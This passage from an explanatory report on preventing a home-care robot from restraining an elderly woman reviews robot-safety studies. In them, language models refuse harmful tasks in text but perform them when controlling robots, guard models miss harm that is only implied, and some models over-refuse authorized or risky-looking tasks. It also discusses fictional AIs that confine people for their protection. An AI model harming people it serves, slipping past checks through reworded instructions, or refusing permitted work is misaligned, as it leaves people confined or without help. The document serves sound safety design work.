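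The best objection is that the planner understands the situation better than a simple circuit. It may know that the woman is hanging from the robot's arm, or that the voice saying "let go" came from the television. The release procedure already allows for both cases by lowering her if the robot is carrying her weight and accepting some unnecessary releases. The planner can also pass on information in advance, such as that a transfer is about to begin. If that report is missing or contradicts the sensors, the release controller should lower her, as in any other case of doubt.

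Recognizing speech may require an AI model too. A small program that detects only a few phrases, such as "stop" and "let go", would be easier to test than the planner and could run on separate hardware. It would miss some requests, so the planner can also monitor speech and start a release when it recognizes a request the small program missed.

A tester can check the whole arrangement by switching off the planner's computer during a hold, a transfer and a walk with the walker. The tester can then replace the planner with a program that always commands the robot to hold on, steer right and stand in the doorway. A volunteer as weak as the woman should still be able to get free, turn left and leave the room.

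## Constraining the AI models that choose the robot's actions

The team also has to constrain what the planner chooses to do. A release controller can free the woman from the robot's arm, but it can't help if the planner has put her walker in another room. She may then be unable to leave, even though the robot isn't touching her, the way to the door is clear, and all the hardware is working.

A planner can restrain someone because it follows instructions from a person who wants her kept in, or because it misjudges what would help her, for example by keeping her seated to prevent falls. It can also fail to account for her wishes at all. The home robot gets most of its instructions from the daughter, and its cameras show where the woman is but not what she wants. AI models generally have trouble inferring unstated wishes. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) quotes a finding from the PRISM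 benchmark that this was "a significant bottleneck for all model families."

### From "don't let her leave" to a moving robot

Suppose the daughter tells the robot "Don't let her leave" on her way out. The order passes through six steps before the robot moves, and different safeguards can act at each step.

1. Speech becomes text. If the speech recognizer drops the word "don't", the robot gets the opposite order. The robot can also identify the speaker here and check whether she may give such an order.
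2. Text becomes a goal. The planner has to work out who "her" is (the cat is female too), what she shouldn't leave, and for how long. The daughter may only have meant "until she's taken her pills." The robot can ask her, or refuse.
3. The goal waits. At seven the woman puts on her coat, and the cameras report a person approaching an exit. The team could require the planner to record what she seems to want before it does anything that affects her.
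4. The goal becomes a plan. Say the planner estimates that talking to her would keep her in 40% of the time, standing in front of the door 90%, and removing her walker while she looks for her keys 97% (invented numbers). If it compares only these figures, it takes the walker. Written rules, refusal training or a second model could reject the plan.
5. The plan becomes actions: go to the hall, grasp the walker, go to the bedroom, open the hand. The robot does each of these every day, so a checker that looks at one action at a time would probably pass them all. A formal rule about where the walker may be would stop the third.
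6. Actions become motion. The force limits, the exit filter and the release controller act here, but none of them intervenes, because the robot touches nobody and the path to the door stays wide enough.

The robot can deal with the order most easily at the second step, while the daughter is still there to discuss it. It can tell her that it won't keep her mother in, and what it will do instead. By the sixth step, nothing left could recognize the problem. The motion safeguards work better against a cruder plan. If the planner had chosen to have the robot stand in front of the door, the exit filter would have moved the robot away.

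### Asking language models to approve a task

In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024) asked four chatbots which tasks on a list were acceptable for a robot. The list mixed ordinary chores with 31 harmful tasks, including theft, blackmail and taking away people's mobility aids. They tested the versions available in December 2023. HuggingChat (running Llama 2) accepted 10 of the harmful tasks, ChatGPT (running GPT-3.5) accepted 8, Google's Gemini accepted 3, and Microsoft's Copilot accepted 1.

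Taking away the mobility aids was the only harmful task that all four chatbots accepted, and the only one that Copilot accepted. Azeem and colleagues argue that a robot should do this only if it has asked the person's permission or works somewhere that guarantees permission, and the prompt mentioned none. The task is informative for a design team because waiters move walkers all the time, and this ordinary act becomes harmful when the owner hasn't agreed. The chatbots' answers seem to have depended only on the act. Two of them similarly rejected "sexual predation" by name but accepted an instruction to photograph a shower room every 15 minutes.

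The evidence is thin because the researchers ran each version of the prompt only once per chatbot, and the models are now several generations old. The 2026 tests described below use current models but different tasks, so they don't show whether a current model would still take the walker.

When the researchers asked only how feasible each task was, and counted "feasible" as approval, the chatbots got about a fifth of the tasks wrong. This fell to about an eighth when the researchers also asked whether the task was acceptable, a question that a robot's control program may never include in its prompts.

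### Refusing in text and obeying in motion

*Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (Sun, Leet and colleagues, 2026) compares what models refuse in conversation with what they refuse when they control a robot. Its benchmark, RoboHarm, has five tasks. One is to stab "the thing that's not the bread", which is a baby doll. The others, such as putting a can of compressed air on a burner or a lithium power bank in water, sound harmless until one looks at the objects. The study tested seven models: Gemini 3.8 Flash, two Claude models (Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5) and four from OpenAI (GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra).

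In text, the models refused 73% of the requests. When the same models controlled a simulated two-armed robot, using its cameras and choosing where its grippers went, they refused 19%. Telling them what the objects were did not raise the refusal rate (18%). Six of the models then controlled a real robot in the same way and refused 18% of 612 trials. Three of those six also controlled it by setting joint angles and refused 41% of 252 trials. GPT-5.6 Sol refused every text request but no trials on the real robot.

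A model that refuses the instruction "don't let her leave" in a chat window may still position the robot in front of the door when it is controlling one. This is the main limit of using text tests to evaluate a planner.

The transcripts give some idea of why. Often the model misidentified the object, for example describing the doll as "a white bag-like object". Sometimes it identified the object but didn't work out the consequences of its action. Claude Fable 5.1 read the labels on the bleach and ammonia in 21 of 22 trials, and in 18 of those 21 it tried to pour the two together. A planner could likewise recognize a walker without inferring that the woman can't get up without it. In a few cases, GPT-5.6 Sol stabbed the doll after correctly identifying it.

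Only 12 of the 214 safety refusals on the real robot came partway through a task. Sun and colleagues infer that models check for harm at the start and rarely afterward. This pattern is poorly suited to preventing physical coercion, because help often becomes restraint partway through a task, when the person changes her mind.

The study is limited because each task had only one wording, a language model labeled the simulated runs, and stabbing a doll isn't clearly wrong. None of the five tasks involves restraining anyone. Still, the drop was large and appeared in every model.

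It is less clear why models carry out harmful actions that they refuse in text. Sun and colleagues think that safety training in text fails to generalize to action. *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting* (2026) offers a more mundane explanation for the same control software, Inspect Robots. The software repeatedly prompts the model for the next motion toward the user's goal, but never for a judgment on whether the robot should pursue that goal. When asked whether it would put a knife in a toy basket that children reach into, a model says no, but in the control loop it reaches for the knife. In 15 harmful trials across three household tasks, GPT-6 Astra never refused and completed the harm in four. A check on whether the robot should pursue the goal would have stopped all 15 trials and flagged none of the harmless controls. Fifteen trials is a small sample, but if this explanation is even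 partly right, adding such a check would be an easy part of the remedy.

#### Models that output only movements

*What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (2026) points out that the vision-language-action models it studied can't refuse instructions, because they output only actions. Its experiments changed only the stated purpose of the act and kept the act itself, the objects and the scene the same. Guard models, which screen instructions before the robot gets them, mostly caught instructions that stated the harm bluntly. In up to 95% of harmful runs, the robot finished the task and no guard flagged it.

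A guard that screens the robot's instructions would probably pass "Put her walker in the hall, she needs a quiet evening," even though it has the same effect as the blunter "Put her walker in the hall so she can't get up."

Robot training may make this worse. Before the training, a simple classifier could use a model's internal activity to separate harmful from harmless instructions almost perfectly. Afterward, the classifier was much less accurate, especially when the harm was only implied.

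### Comparing the safeguards

#### Written rules in the prompt

The simplest safeguard is to put a list of rules, which researchers call a constitution, in front of every request the planner receives. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues at Google DeepMind had AI models write hundreds of constitutions based on pictures of homes and offices to which other models had added hazards. They tested the rules on their ASIMOV benchmark, which shows a model a scene or a short description with an instruction, asks whether the instruction is undesirable, and compares the answer with people's.

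Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with people 83.6% of the time without any rules and 87.7% with the best rule set. In a second test, the researchers told the model to swap good and bad but still obey its constitution, and the same rules raised agreement from 33.6% to 80.9%. The paper's headline figure of 84.3% is the average of the two scores with the rules. So written rules help much more when a model judges badly without them than when it already judges well.

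The best rule set had 128 rules and about 298,000 characters, or perhaps 75,000 tokens to process with each request. Sermanet and colleagues acknowledge that this causes a long delay. A set about 1/24 as long averaged 82.3% and seems like the better choice.

Adding rules doesn't resolve conflicts between them. One generated constitution requires the robot to "always prioritize the safety and well-being of humans" and to obtain consent before any action. The first rule seems to favor following the daughter's order to keep the woman in, and the second forbids it. Rules can also be applied too broadly. In a live demonstration, the model objected to cutting a banana because its constitution protected fragile items.

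The researchers tried to repair rules automatically by having a model repeatedly invent a situation in which a rule gives the wrong result and add an amendment to cover it. Five rounds raised one constitution's average score from 68.7% to 80.6%, but ten rounds lowered Asimov's Three Laws from 75.1% to 67.7%. A team should be careful about using this method on rules about restraint, because "never keep her in" could easily become "never keep her in unless this prevents harm," which is the daughter's argument. It would be safer to write the priority into the rule: "Her safety is not a reason to restrict her movement, except in the cases on this list."

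Later versions of ASIMOV more closely match what a robot does. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) presents ASIMOV-2.0, which tested the major models of September 2025 on estimating injury risk, respecting a particular robot's limits (such as a 10 kg payload per arm) and spotting danger in videos. Parada's *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (2026) introduces ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests whether a supervising model rejects unsafe commands to the action model and asks a person when it is uncertain.

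These benchmarks are likely to miss cases where a robot restrains someone without injuring them, such as by keeping a woman stuck in an armchair all evening, because both versions with an injury section built it from injury reports. Parada also reports that Google's new reasoning model is better at bringing the robot to a safe stop when someone comes too close, but a robot that stops in a kitchen doorway blocks the way. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* notes that current benchmarks of timely safety responses lack end-to-end timing on real robots.

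#### Training on refusals

A team can also train the action model on examples of instructions it should refuse. *HazardArena* (2026) did this with π0, a vision-language-action model, on a single real arm. Each of five task groups paired harmless instructions with a hazardous one that needed similar movements, and the arm ran 100 trials of each. After training only on safe examples, it completed the hazardous task in 39.6% of trials. After training that included refusals, it did so in 0.4%, while its success rate on safe tasks hardly changed (46.0% and 47.4%).

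That is a large improvement, and it needs no extra check while the robot is running. It is less clear how far the improvement extends. The robot failed at more than half of the safe tasks, and *HazardArena* warns that a low rate of completed harm doesn't prove that the model refused because the task was harmful. The figures also may not hold for π0's successor, π0.5.

For a model that produces only movements, refusing presumably means keeping still. This is fine if the robot is about to hand over something dangerous, but if it is already gripping someone's forearm, keeping still continues the restraint that the person objects to. The training examples would therefore have to include letting go.

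#### A second model that checks the first

*LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) puts a second model between the planner and the robot. This model checks the task before planning starts, each action before it runs, and the irreversible steps of pouring and opening the gripper. Each time, it uses the camera images to give a safety score, and the robot may proceed only if the score is above a set threshold. The planner and the checker receive the same written safety rules.

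The team tested this on 92 simulated tasks and 13 on a real arm, such as carrying a drink past a laptop. In simulation, the share of harmful runs fell from 11.2% to zero for GPT-6 Astra, from 9.1% to 5.8% for Gemini 4 Argon and from 61.2% to 12.7% for GPT-6 Luna. On the real arm, Grok 4.7 still caused harm in 38% of runs, down from 77%. Four other models caused no harm, but with only 13 runs each, their true rates could plausibly be as high as 20%.

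It's hard to say how much of this the second model achieved, because the experiments didn't test it separately from the planner. In simulation, the second model blocked about half of the unsafe goals at the start, and the planner, which had the same rules, rejected the rest.

The delay depends on which model checks the actions. A fast model that only returns scores added about four seconds, or 1.66%, to a task of just over four minutes. A general-purpose model took about 20 seconds per check, and a task needed ten or more checks, which would add over three minutes. Neither is fast enough for release, where the arms have to stop within 0.1 seconds.

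The gripper check would be harmful on the home robot. Asking a model for approval before opening the hand makes sense when the robot is holding a phone over a bowl of water, but when it is holding the woman's wrist, she stays held until the model approves her release. A checker must therefore not be able to delay or block movements that free a person.

Zhu and colleagues also found that models became overcautious near people. On the real robot, none of the four best models completed a task that required moving a cleaver around someone's hand or handing someone a small knife, and many trials hardly began. Harm rates therefore need to be reported with completion rates. In the same study, a commercial robot service called the Dream API caused no harm in 39 simulated runs but completed only 28% safely, while another, PokeBot's RoboAPI, caused harm in 59% and completed none.

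Sermanet and colleagues go further and propose a physically separate "safety brain" that would check everything the main model sends to the robot's body. They built only some secondary checks. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares such layers to slices of Swiss cheese, none of them a perfect barrier. Adding a layer helps only if it catches errors the others miss. All four chatbots in the Azeem study approved taking the mobility aids, even though they ran on models from three developers, so a second model may well make the same mistake as the first.

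#### Formal rules checked at run time

A formal rule refers only to things that the robot can measure, so a simple program can check it without understanding the situation. The home robot might have these two:

- If the robot has moved an object on the list of things she needs, the object must be within 1 m of her again after 30 seconds, unless she asked for it to be elsewhere.
- The robot may not touch the handle of the front door unless she has asked it to or a current authorization is on file.

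The comparisons themselves take well under a millisecond. Finding the walker in the camera images takes longer and is more likely to go wrong.

*Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) tested a separate layer that checks rules before and during each action and can interrupt the robot or hand control to a person. In 1,000 simulated trials, the layer intercepted 96.2% of unauthorized actions. Filters that only check beforehand, such as a constitution, did equally well at intercepting these. When conditions changed after an action had started, the layer detected 61.3% of the resulting violations, while the other methods detected none. It also reduced the share of unsafe actions that continued from 100% to 22.2%.

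A check that runs during the action is much better at preventing physical coercion than one that runs only beforehand, but the layer still let unsafe actions continue more than one time in five, which is too often when a robot is holding someone. The layer recovered in 90.7% of cases, but only in simulation. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety in embodied AI, cautions that resetting a simulated episode doesn't demonstrate physical recovery.

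The weak point of formal rules is that their lists can be incomplete. If the list of things a person needs includes her walker, glasses and phone but omits her shoes, the planner can still tidy her shoes away. The table gives a rough judgment, not a measurement, of which safeguards would catch each of four cases.

| What happens | Rules in the prompt | Refusal training | Second model | Formal rule |
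|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her daughter says "Don't let her leave" | Likely, if they mention restraint | Likely, if the examples did | Likely | Only once the robot acts on it |
| The planner moves her walker to another room | Only if they mention walkers | Unlikely | Possible, if it knows she needs it | Yes |
| The planner puts her shoes away so that she will stay in | Unlikely | Unlikely | Possible | Only if shoes are on the list |
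| She changes her mind while the robot is holding her | Unlikely | Unlikely | Probably too late | Yes, in the release controller |

A reasonable combination would be a short constitution that states how to prioritize safety and freedom, a fast second model to check plans, and formal rules for the walker, the doors and every hold. People can deliberately bypass safeguards that rely on a model's judgment, which is another reason to keep the force limits and the release controller outside the models' control.

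### Who may give which orders

All of these checks depend on whose instructions count. The daughter bought the robot, so her instructions should probably come first for vacuuming and recharging, but owning it gives her no authority over her mother's body. Azeem and colleagues also draw attention to domestic abuse carried out through household technology, so in some homes someone needs protection from the owner.

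For anything that affects the woman's body or movement, the robot should give priority to her current objection, then to instructions from the nurse that fall within the nurse's job, then to the daughter's instructions, then to anyone else's. The table applies this ranking to three kinds of orders.

| Who gives the order | Release her | Touch or hold her | Keep her in |
|---|---|---|---|
| The woman | Always | Yes | She can ask for this and cancel it at any time |
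| The nurse | Always | For agreed care, unless she objects | Only with a decision recorded for that occasion |
| Her daughter | Always | Only if she agrees | Only with a decision recorded for that occasion |
| A visitor or neighbor | Always | Only in an emergency, if she can't respond | Never |

Under the first two columns, anyone may order release, but only some people may order contact. The great advantage is that the robot doesn't need to know who is speaking before it lets go, so misidentifying the speaker can't make it wrongly obey a release order. It can still wrongly obey an order for contact. If the robot misidentifies 2% of speakers, and people without authority, mostly the grandchild, tell it to grab her five times a week, it will wrongly obey about five times a year.

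The planner also has to go by the table, not by how risky an order sounds. *AgentBoundary* (2026) tested this distinction with software agents, not robots. GPT-5.5 acted safely in 99.5% of unauthorized tasks that looked routine but completed only 28.7% of authorized tasks that looked risky. A planner that behaved the same way could wrongly refuse when the woman asks it to unlock the front door at ten at night. She is entitled to go out, so leaving the door locked would confine her.

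The simple rule fails in several situations, some easier to repair than others.

A grandchild might discover that shouting "let go" makes the robot lower their grandmother into her chair, and shout it every time she tries to get up. Each release is safe, but together they keep her in the chair all afternoon. After the second "let go", the robot could ask her whether she wants to get up and follow her answer for the rest of that transfer.

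Suppose a man at the front door tells the robot to move, but the woman wants it to stay. If the rule that "anyone may order release" covered him, the robot would have to let any stranger in. The robotaxi passenger whose attacker hammered on the windows needed the same kind of barrier. The rule should therefore apply to people who want to get out of somewhere or out of the robot's grip, not to people who want to get in.

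Suppose a woman is unconscious and bleeding on her kitchen floor, and the only other person there is a neighbor who can't kneel. He asks the robot to press a towel on the wound. A strict rule against touching people without their consent would prevent the robot from helping. The table makes an exception for such emergencies, but someone could abuse it by claiming an emergency when a person is only asleep. The robot should therefore call an ambulance before it touches the woman, record everything, and stop if she resists.

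A woman who knows that her confusion gets worse at dusk might tell the robot one clear-headed morning, "Don't let me go out tonight, whatever I tell you." In the evening she wants to go. The robot moves aside because her current objection takes priority over her earlier instruction. She therefore loses the ability to bind herself in advance, which she might reasonably want. The robot can play back what she said in the morning, which may be enough, but on some evenings it won't be. The alternative is a robot that holds people back because of a recording, and a design team has no good way to test whether the recording still reflects what she wants.

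Finally, the daughter says, "Don't help her up after nine." The rule doesn't cover this instruction because it doesn't call for contact or blocking, and a planner would probably treat it as an ordinary limit on the robot's working hours. But if the woman can't stand up without help, obeying it keeps her in the armchair until morning. The team needs another rule that only the woman can tell the robot to withhold the help she needs to get up, reach the door or use the phone. If the robot can't give that help, it has to call someone who can.

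## Allowing for what fiction and news lead people to expect

The home robot's arm gives way to a push of 30 N, but only if the woman pushes it. If she believes that robots are too strong to move, she may sit still behind an arm she could easily push aside. She has probably never tried to push a robot, so her beliefs about them must come from elsewhere. In *Reading Robots*, DeFalco quotes the roboticist Alan Winfield as saying that "most people's expectations of robots owe much more to fiction than reality." Fiction also reaches lawmakers, since supporters of the Massachusetts bill on robots that restrain people cite films.

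### How a duty to protect becomes a duty to confine

Isaac Asimov set out his Three Laws of Robotics in the 1942 story "Runaround". The First Law forbids a robot to hurt people, or to stand by while they come to harm. Under the Second Law, it must obey human orders unless they conflict with the First, and the Third requires it to protect itself unless that conflicts with the other two.

When the woman says "let me past", she is giving an order, which comes under the Second Law. If the robot predicts that she might fall in the garden, the First Law overrides that order. The order of authority proposed for the home robot almost reverses this by putting her release above everything except the force limits.

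The First Law also has no threshold. The rough test given earlier weighs the harm that a stop would probably prevent against the harm of stopping the person. Read literally, the First Law leaves out the harm of stopping her, so any chance of injury is enough to justify a stop. A robot could count the restraint as a harm, but then the First Law would both require and forbid stopping her, with no way to choose.

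In Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947), the duty to protect people leads robots to control them. Small black robots called humanoids arrive in a town with a single directive, "to serve and obey, and guard men from harm." They offer their services free and soon run the police and the banks. *Perfect Servants* (Stoddard, 2006) describes how they forbid the main character's wife to cook, because kitchens contain sharp tools and hot surfaces. They also forbid her to drive in the country, because drivers have accidents, or to read novels, because novels are about unhappy people in danger. The humanoids perform brain surgery on anyone who resists, which leaves the person content.

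Stoddard argues that Asimov's and Williamson's rules rest on the same assumptions, although Asimov saw promise in them and Williamson saw a threat to freedom. The Libertarian Futurist Society's *Robots, liberty and the tyranny of “benevolence”* credits Williamson with viewing Asimov's helpful robots differently instead of returning to the older plot of hostile ones.

The story is useful to a design team because each of the humanoids' bans has a reason, such as the knives in a kitchen. A checker that looked at one ban at a time might approve them all, just as a checker that looked at single actions would let the home robot take away the walker. The team therefore has to limit the total effect of the robot's restrictions as well as each one.

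The humanoids operate on their own inventor, Sledge, who then says he is happy in their care. Anyone who checked only whether he was content would find nothing wrong with his situation. The charities told the UK Supreme Court something similar about people who seem content with their confinement.

In a 1991 interview, Williamson traced the story's emotional force to his early childhood on a remote Mexican ranch. His mother was terrified of the surroundings and kept him too long in a crib his father had built. He felt overprotected by people he "couldn't hate because I loved them." The woman might feel much the same about a robot her daughter chose for her, and might not complain to either of them.

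### A curfew and a care bed

In "The Evitable Conflict", another of Asimov's stories, machines that plan the world economy make small errors that each make their human opponents lose money or influence. Stoddard reads the story as approving of this. The 2004 film "I, Robot" has a similar idea, but its machines use open force instead of quiet steering. A central computer, VIKI, concludes that people will destroy themselves unless someone controls them, and it sends household robots into the streets to enforce a curfew.

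VIKI's goal concerns humanity as a whole, so no individual's objection can count for much against it. VIKI can also change every robot's behavior at once through a permanent network link, and the robots return to normal as soon as the hero destroys VIKI. Such a link is a realistic hazard, because the home robot's maker could send a faulty update to 10,000 households in one night. Updates to the planner therefore shouldn't be able to change the force limits or the release controller. A malfunction was apparently enough to stop the robotaxis in Wuhan, so this kind of failure doesn't require a computer with a plan, although the film suggests it does.

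The Japanese animated film "Roujin Z" (1991) is closest to the home robot. Officials choose Kijuro Takazawa, an 87-year-old widower, without his consent to test a robotic bed that feeds, washes and exercises him. He can call for help only because the bed's electronics send his thoughts to a nursing student's computer. Later, a group of elderly hackers give the bed the voice of his dead wife. When he wishes to go to the beach, the bed breaks out of the hospital and sets off with him inside.

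The film is a farce, but several of its details would belong in a real risk assessment:

- Someone else consents on the patient's behalf.
- The patient can't reach anybody except through the machine that holds him.
- The bed runs on a nuclear reactor and, in a meltdown, seals itself in concrete with the patient inside. This protects everyone except him.
- The bed treats a passing wish as an order and carries it out to the end. A robot that obeys someone too persistently can also take them where they no longer want to go.

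"Roujin Z" also has a secret weapons program, which gives the audience a villain but would send an engineer looking in the wrong place.

Science fiction appears to blame machines' bad decisions on misinterpreted instructions more often than on bad motives. For *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025), Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani had a language model tag the reasons for bad decisions by machines in 13,058 moments from 783 works. The most common were misinterpreted instructions (14.8%), utilitarian calculation (14.6%) and conflicting goals (11.9%). Self-preservation accounted for 5.1% and strategic advantage for 0.3%. The count relies on the model's memory of the stories.

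The ten most common reasons don't include a broken part or a failure to notice someone. But the researchers looked only for moments in which a machine made a decision, so they would not have counted a jammed gripper, and their results don't show how often one appears in fiction.

News can also make a malfunction look deliberate. Deseret News (2026) reports that a video of Unitree's H1 humanoid went viral in May 2025 when the robot malfunctioned and seemed to attack its handlers. Someone in a robot's grip may push it or look for a switch if they think it is malfunctioning, but may expect it to fight back if they think it is attacking.

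### Testing AI models on dilemmas from fiction

Sermanet and Majumdar, who also worked on the robot constitutions described earlier, built SciFi-Benchmark to test how AI models would judge the choices that fictional machines face. They and Sindhwani constructed it as follows:

1. A language model listed 824 works in which a robot or AI makes an important decision. These include films, novels and 95 scientific books.
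2. Working from memory, the model described the key moments, what the machine did, and what else it could have done, good or bad. This produced 9,056 questions with 53,384 possible answers.
3. Three people labeled the 264 answers to 51 of the questions, which came from six works, including "2001: A Space Odyssey", "The Terminator" and "Runaround". The raters agreed completely on 189 answers.
4. Gemini 1.5 Pro judged those 189 answers, first without rules and then with each of 182 constitutions.

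As with the ASIMOV benchmark, the researchers also ran the test with good and bad swapped. The table shows how often the judgments matched the raters' judgments.

| Who or what decides | Normal test | Good and bad swapped |
|---|---|---|
| The machines in the stories | 21.2% | Not applicable |
| Gemini without rules | 79.4% | 23.3% |
| Gemini with Asimov's Three Laws | 91.0% | 70.9% |
| Gemini with the Three Laws, amended once by a model | 95.8% | 45.0% |
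| Gemini with 128 rules from fiction, amended ten times | 91.5% | 92.3% |

The paper emphasizes the rise from 79.4% to 95.8%, but the two figures come from different questions. The model judged whether an answer was desirable when it had no rules, and whether the answer broke the rules when it had them. The researchers acknowledge that the second question is usually easier.

The differences between constitutions are also small. Scores of 95.8% and 91.0% correspond to 181 and 172 of the 189 answers, so one amendment to the Three Laws changed the result by nine answers. When researchers try 182 constitutions on so few answers, the best score will be partly due to luck.

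Agreement among three raters doesn't show that a question is settled. If one person in five would disagree with an answer, three raters chosen at random would still be unanimous about half the time (0.8³ + 0.2³ = 0.52). This matters little when the question is whether to launch nuclear missiles, but it does matter when many sensible people disagree, as they do about whether to keep an old woman indoors.

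Sermanet and colleagues go further and suggest that a broadly capable AI is unlikely to misread an instruction as badly as the imagined machine that turns the whole world into paperclips. Their results are weak support for this, because they show that a model can pick out the answers people approve of in stories that were probably in its training data. A robot's planner could choose the approved answer in text and still have the robot take the walker away.

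The benchmark is more useful as a quick first screen. A team would have good reason to reject a planner that got these questions wrong, but passing is only weak evidence that a planner can be trusted. The example closest to physical coercion comes from "2001", where the computer HAL refuses to let an astronaut back into the ship. It's an easy case because the closed door would kill him, so the home robot's team needs cases in which a closed door hurts nobody.

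The team could write its own questions in the same way. A good first one, based on Williamson's kitchen, would be, "She wants to cook supper. She cut her finger last week. What do I do?" The raters should include older people and people who receive care. The team should keep the questions on which raters disagree, because those show where the robot has to ask someone.

The swapped test can also help with writing rules. Sermanet and colleagues suspect that specific rules hold up better because they depend less on the model's idea of good. Their example is "Do not exit the fenced area," which a model can apply without judging whether leaving would be good. A rule against touching the front door handle would have the same advantage.

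But rules taken from stories can carry over the stories' conflicts. One rule based on the play "R.U.R." forbade violence against humans "unless in immediate self-defense," and the researchers' amending process identified this exception as a loophole. In the home robot's rules, the exception to look for is "unless it is for her own protection."

### Whether films change what people expect

Horstmann and Krämer (2019), in *Great Expectations?*, interviewed 13 students in their twenties and early thirties about social robots. Nine mentioned robot films, and seven mentioned a fear of robots rising up against people. Yet twelve said they didn't expect a robot to have a will of its own. People may repeat the fears they see in films without really believing that robots will have wills of their own.

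The researchers then surveyed 433 adults online, mostly women, with an average age of 29. Only 46 had ever met a social robot. On average, participants remembered about nine of the 25 fictional robots on a list. The researchers compared this number with how strongly people expected robots to break free and threaten humanity, on a scale from 1 to 5.

People who remembered more of the fictional robots that participants generally saw as bad expected more trouble from real ones. With the other measured factors held equal, someone one standard deviation above average in villains remembered scored 0.28 standard deviations higher on the scale (the standardized coefficient). Each extra villain went with a score 0.08 points higher, so someone who remembered all nine, including HAL and the household robots of "I, Robot", would score about 0.7 points higher than someone who remembered none.

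That is a noticeable difference, but the whole set of factors explained only 5.6% of the variation between people. Knowledge of villains had no significant link with general anxiety about humanoid robots. Enthusiasm for technology was much more strongly linked to that anxiety, with a coefficient of −0.32.

In the survey, people with more exposure to robots, whether in fiction, in news reports or in person, also rated robots' abilities higher (a coefficient of 0.36). This association may matter more for coercion, because someone who overestimates a robot's abilities may assume that it is standing in the doorway for a good reason. Fiction contributed most to the combined measure of exposure, though the analysis doesn't isolate its effect. Horstmann and Krämer also cite an earlier study in which films' portrayals of humanlike thinking correlated with what people expected of real robots.

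None of this shows that films cause the expectations. People who already fear robots may watch or remember more films about them. The researchers point out that they didn't randomize the order of the questionnaires, so the questions about film robots could have influenced later answers. The survey also predates the sale of home humanoids such as NEO, so expectations may have changed since.

People don't always imagine robots failing the way they do in films. *Imagining human–robot encounters* draws on 158 stories in which participants imagined meeting a robot at a youth center. In the negative stories, the robot was unresponsive, rude or socially incompetent. These failures seem closer to ignoring someone who says "excuse me" than to enforcing a curfew, although a youth center probably doesn't make people think of armed robots enforcing curfews.

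### When nobody pushes

Fear of an uprising also differs from the belief that matters most here, "I couldn't move that arm." In the incidents described earlier, pedestrians in Chicago instinctively got out of a delivery robot's way, while some people whose hand a robot kept holding pulled free by force. But those people were on their feet in a street or taking part in an experiment, so their reactions are weak evidence of what a frightened woman in an armchair would do.

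The chance that pushing frees someone is

P(free) = P(tries) × P(strong enough, if she tries)

Suppose that 95% of users are strong enough to push the arm away, but only 40% would try (invented numbers). Then 38% of users would get free. If the team lowers the force limit until 99% are strong enough, that share rises only to about 40%. If the team instead keeps the original limit and persuades 90% to try, it rises to about 86%. Beyond a certain point, lowering the limit makes the robot less useful without helping many more people get free.

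The woman could have several reasons not to push. She may think that the arm won't move, that it will push back, or that the robot knows something she doesn't. She may also not want to break something that cost her daughter a lot of money. Showing her that the arm moves deals with the first reason and perhaps the second, but somebody also has to tell her that she is allowed to push it and that this won't damage the robot.

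It is also dangerous for people to assume that a robot can be pushed safely. A visitor who has seen the Unitree video might shove the home robot as hard as he can, and it tips over at about 147 N when its wheels are locked. The base should therefore free its wheels and start to move at the first light pressure, before anyone has reason to push harder. Someone who has learned that this robot yields may also lean on a different one that doesn't.

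A team shouldn't count the force limit as protection for people who don't know about it. Those people depend on the time limits for holding and blocking.

### Appearance, instruction and advertising

A robot's appearance can suggest whether pushing it is acceptable. Eight of Horstmann and Krämer's 13 interviewees wanted a social robot to look rather machinelike so they could easily tell it from a person, although seven wanted some humanlike features. The researchers also cite work in which people expected robots to behave playfully for entertainment and with authority for serious tasks. Giving a care robot an air of authority might therefore meet people's expectations but also make the robot harder to push aside.

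For the home robot, it seems better to avoid anything like a uniform, to lower the head below the woman's eye level when she is sitting, and to keep the arms visibly apart. The covering should also match the mechanism, because a soft, knitted cover over a 60 kg base with locked wheels would lead people to expect the robot to give way when pushed. These suggestions rest on reasoning and on people's stated preferences, which are weak evidence of what people do when something is in their way.

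*Familiarity Breeds Affinity* (2025), a study of employees who dealt with a social robot at work, names a "cute response" among the feelings that shaped their attitudes. Making the robot cute may leave the woman less afraid of it but also more reluctant to shove it.

People also need a visible way to get free of the robot. It could have a brightly colored bar along each forearm and another across the chest, at the height of a seated person's hands, with the word PUSH in large letters. Pushing anywhere on the robot has to work, because an arm that has turned over would hide its bar. The bars should therefore be signs that the designers intended people to push, not switches. The American refrigerator rule is a loose precedent, since it allows an inside release that resembles an ordinary doorknob, but it doesn't show that a label would persuade anyone to push a robot. The team could get a first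 indication by having the robot block a corridor, with and without the bars, and counting how many volunteers push it.

A first-use exercise would show the woman that pushing works. It might take ten minutes:

1. Her daughter or the nurse pushes the robot out of the kitchen doorway while she watches.
2. She does the same.
3. She sits in her armchair, and the robot holds a forearm in front of her without touching her. She pushes it away.
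4. The robot does this again, and she tells it to let go.
5. The nurse switches the robot off, and she pushes the arm once more, so that she knows it moves without power.
6. With her agreement, the robot stands in her way at some point during the following week and records whether she pushes it. It moves after five seconds whatever she does.

The household would repeat the exercise every month, sometimes in the evening, when she is weakest. This would also show whether she can still manage the push as she gets older. If she is confused, she may forget the lesson, which is another reason to keep the time limits.

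The evidence for such an exercise is indirect. In Horstmann and Krämer's survey, people with more experience of real robots expected slightly less trouble from them, but the effect was small (a coefficient of −0.09) and just short of statistical significance. *Familiarity Breeds Affinity* reports that direct contact with a robot significantly changed how employees evaluated it and whether they accepted it. But liking a robot is not the same as knowing how to get away from it, and the exercise could even backfire if the woman became too fond of the robot to push it.

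A team could test this by randomly assigning volunteers to do the exercise or watch an ordinary demonstration. A week later, the team would have the robot block a doorway and count how many people in each group push it within five seconds. With about 30 people in each group, the trial would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 40% to 75% in the share who push.

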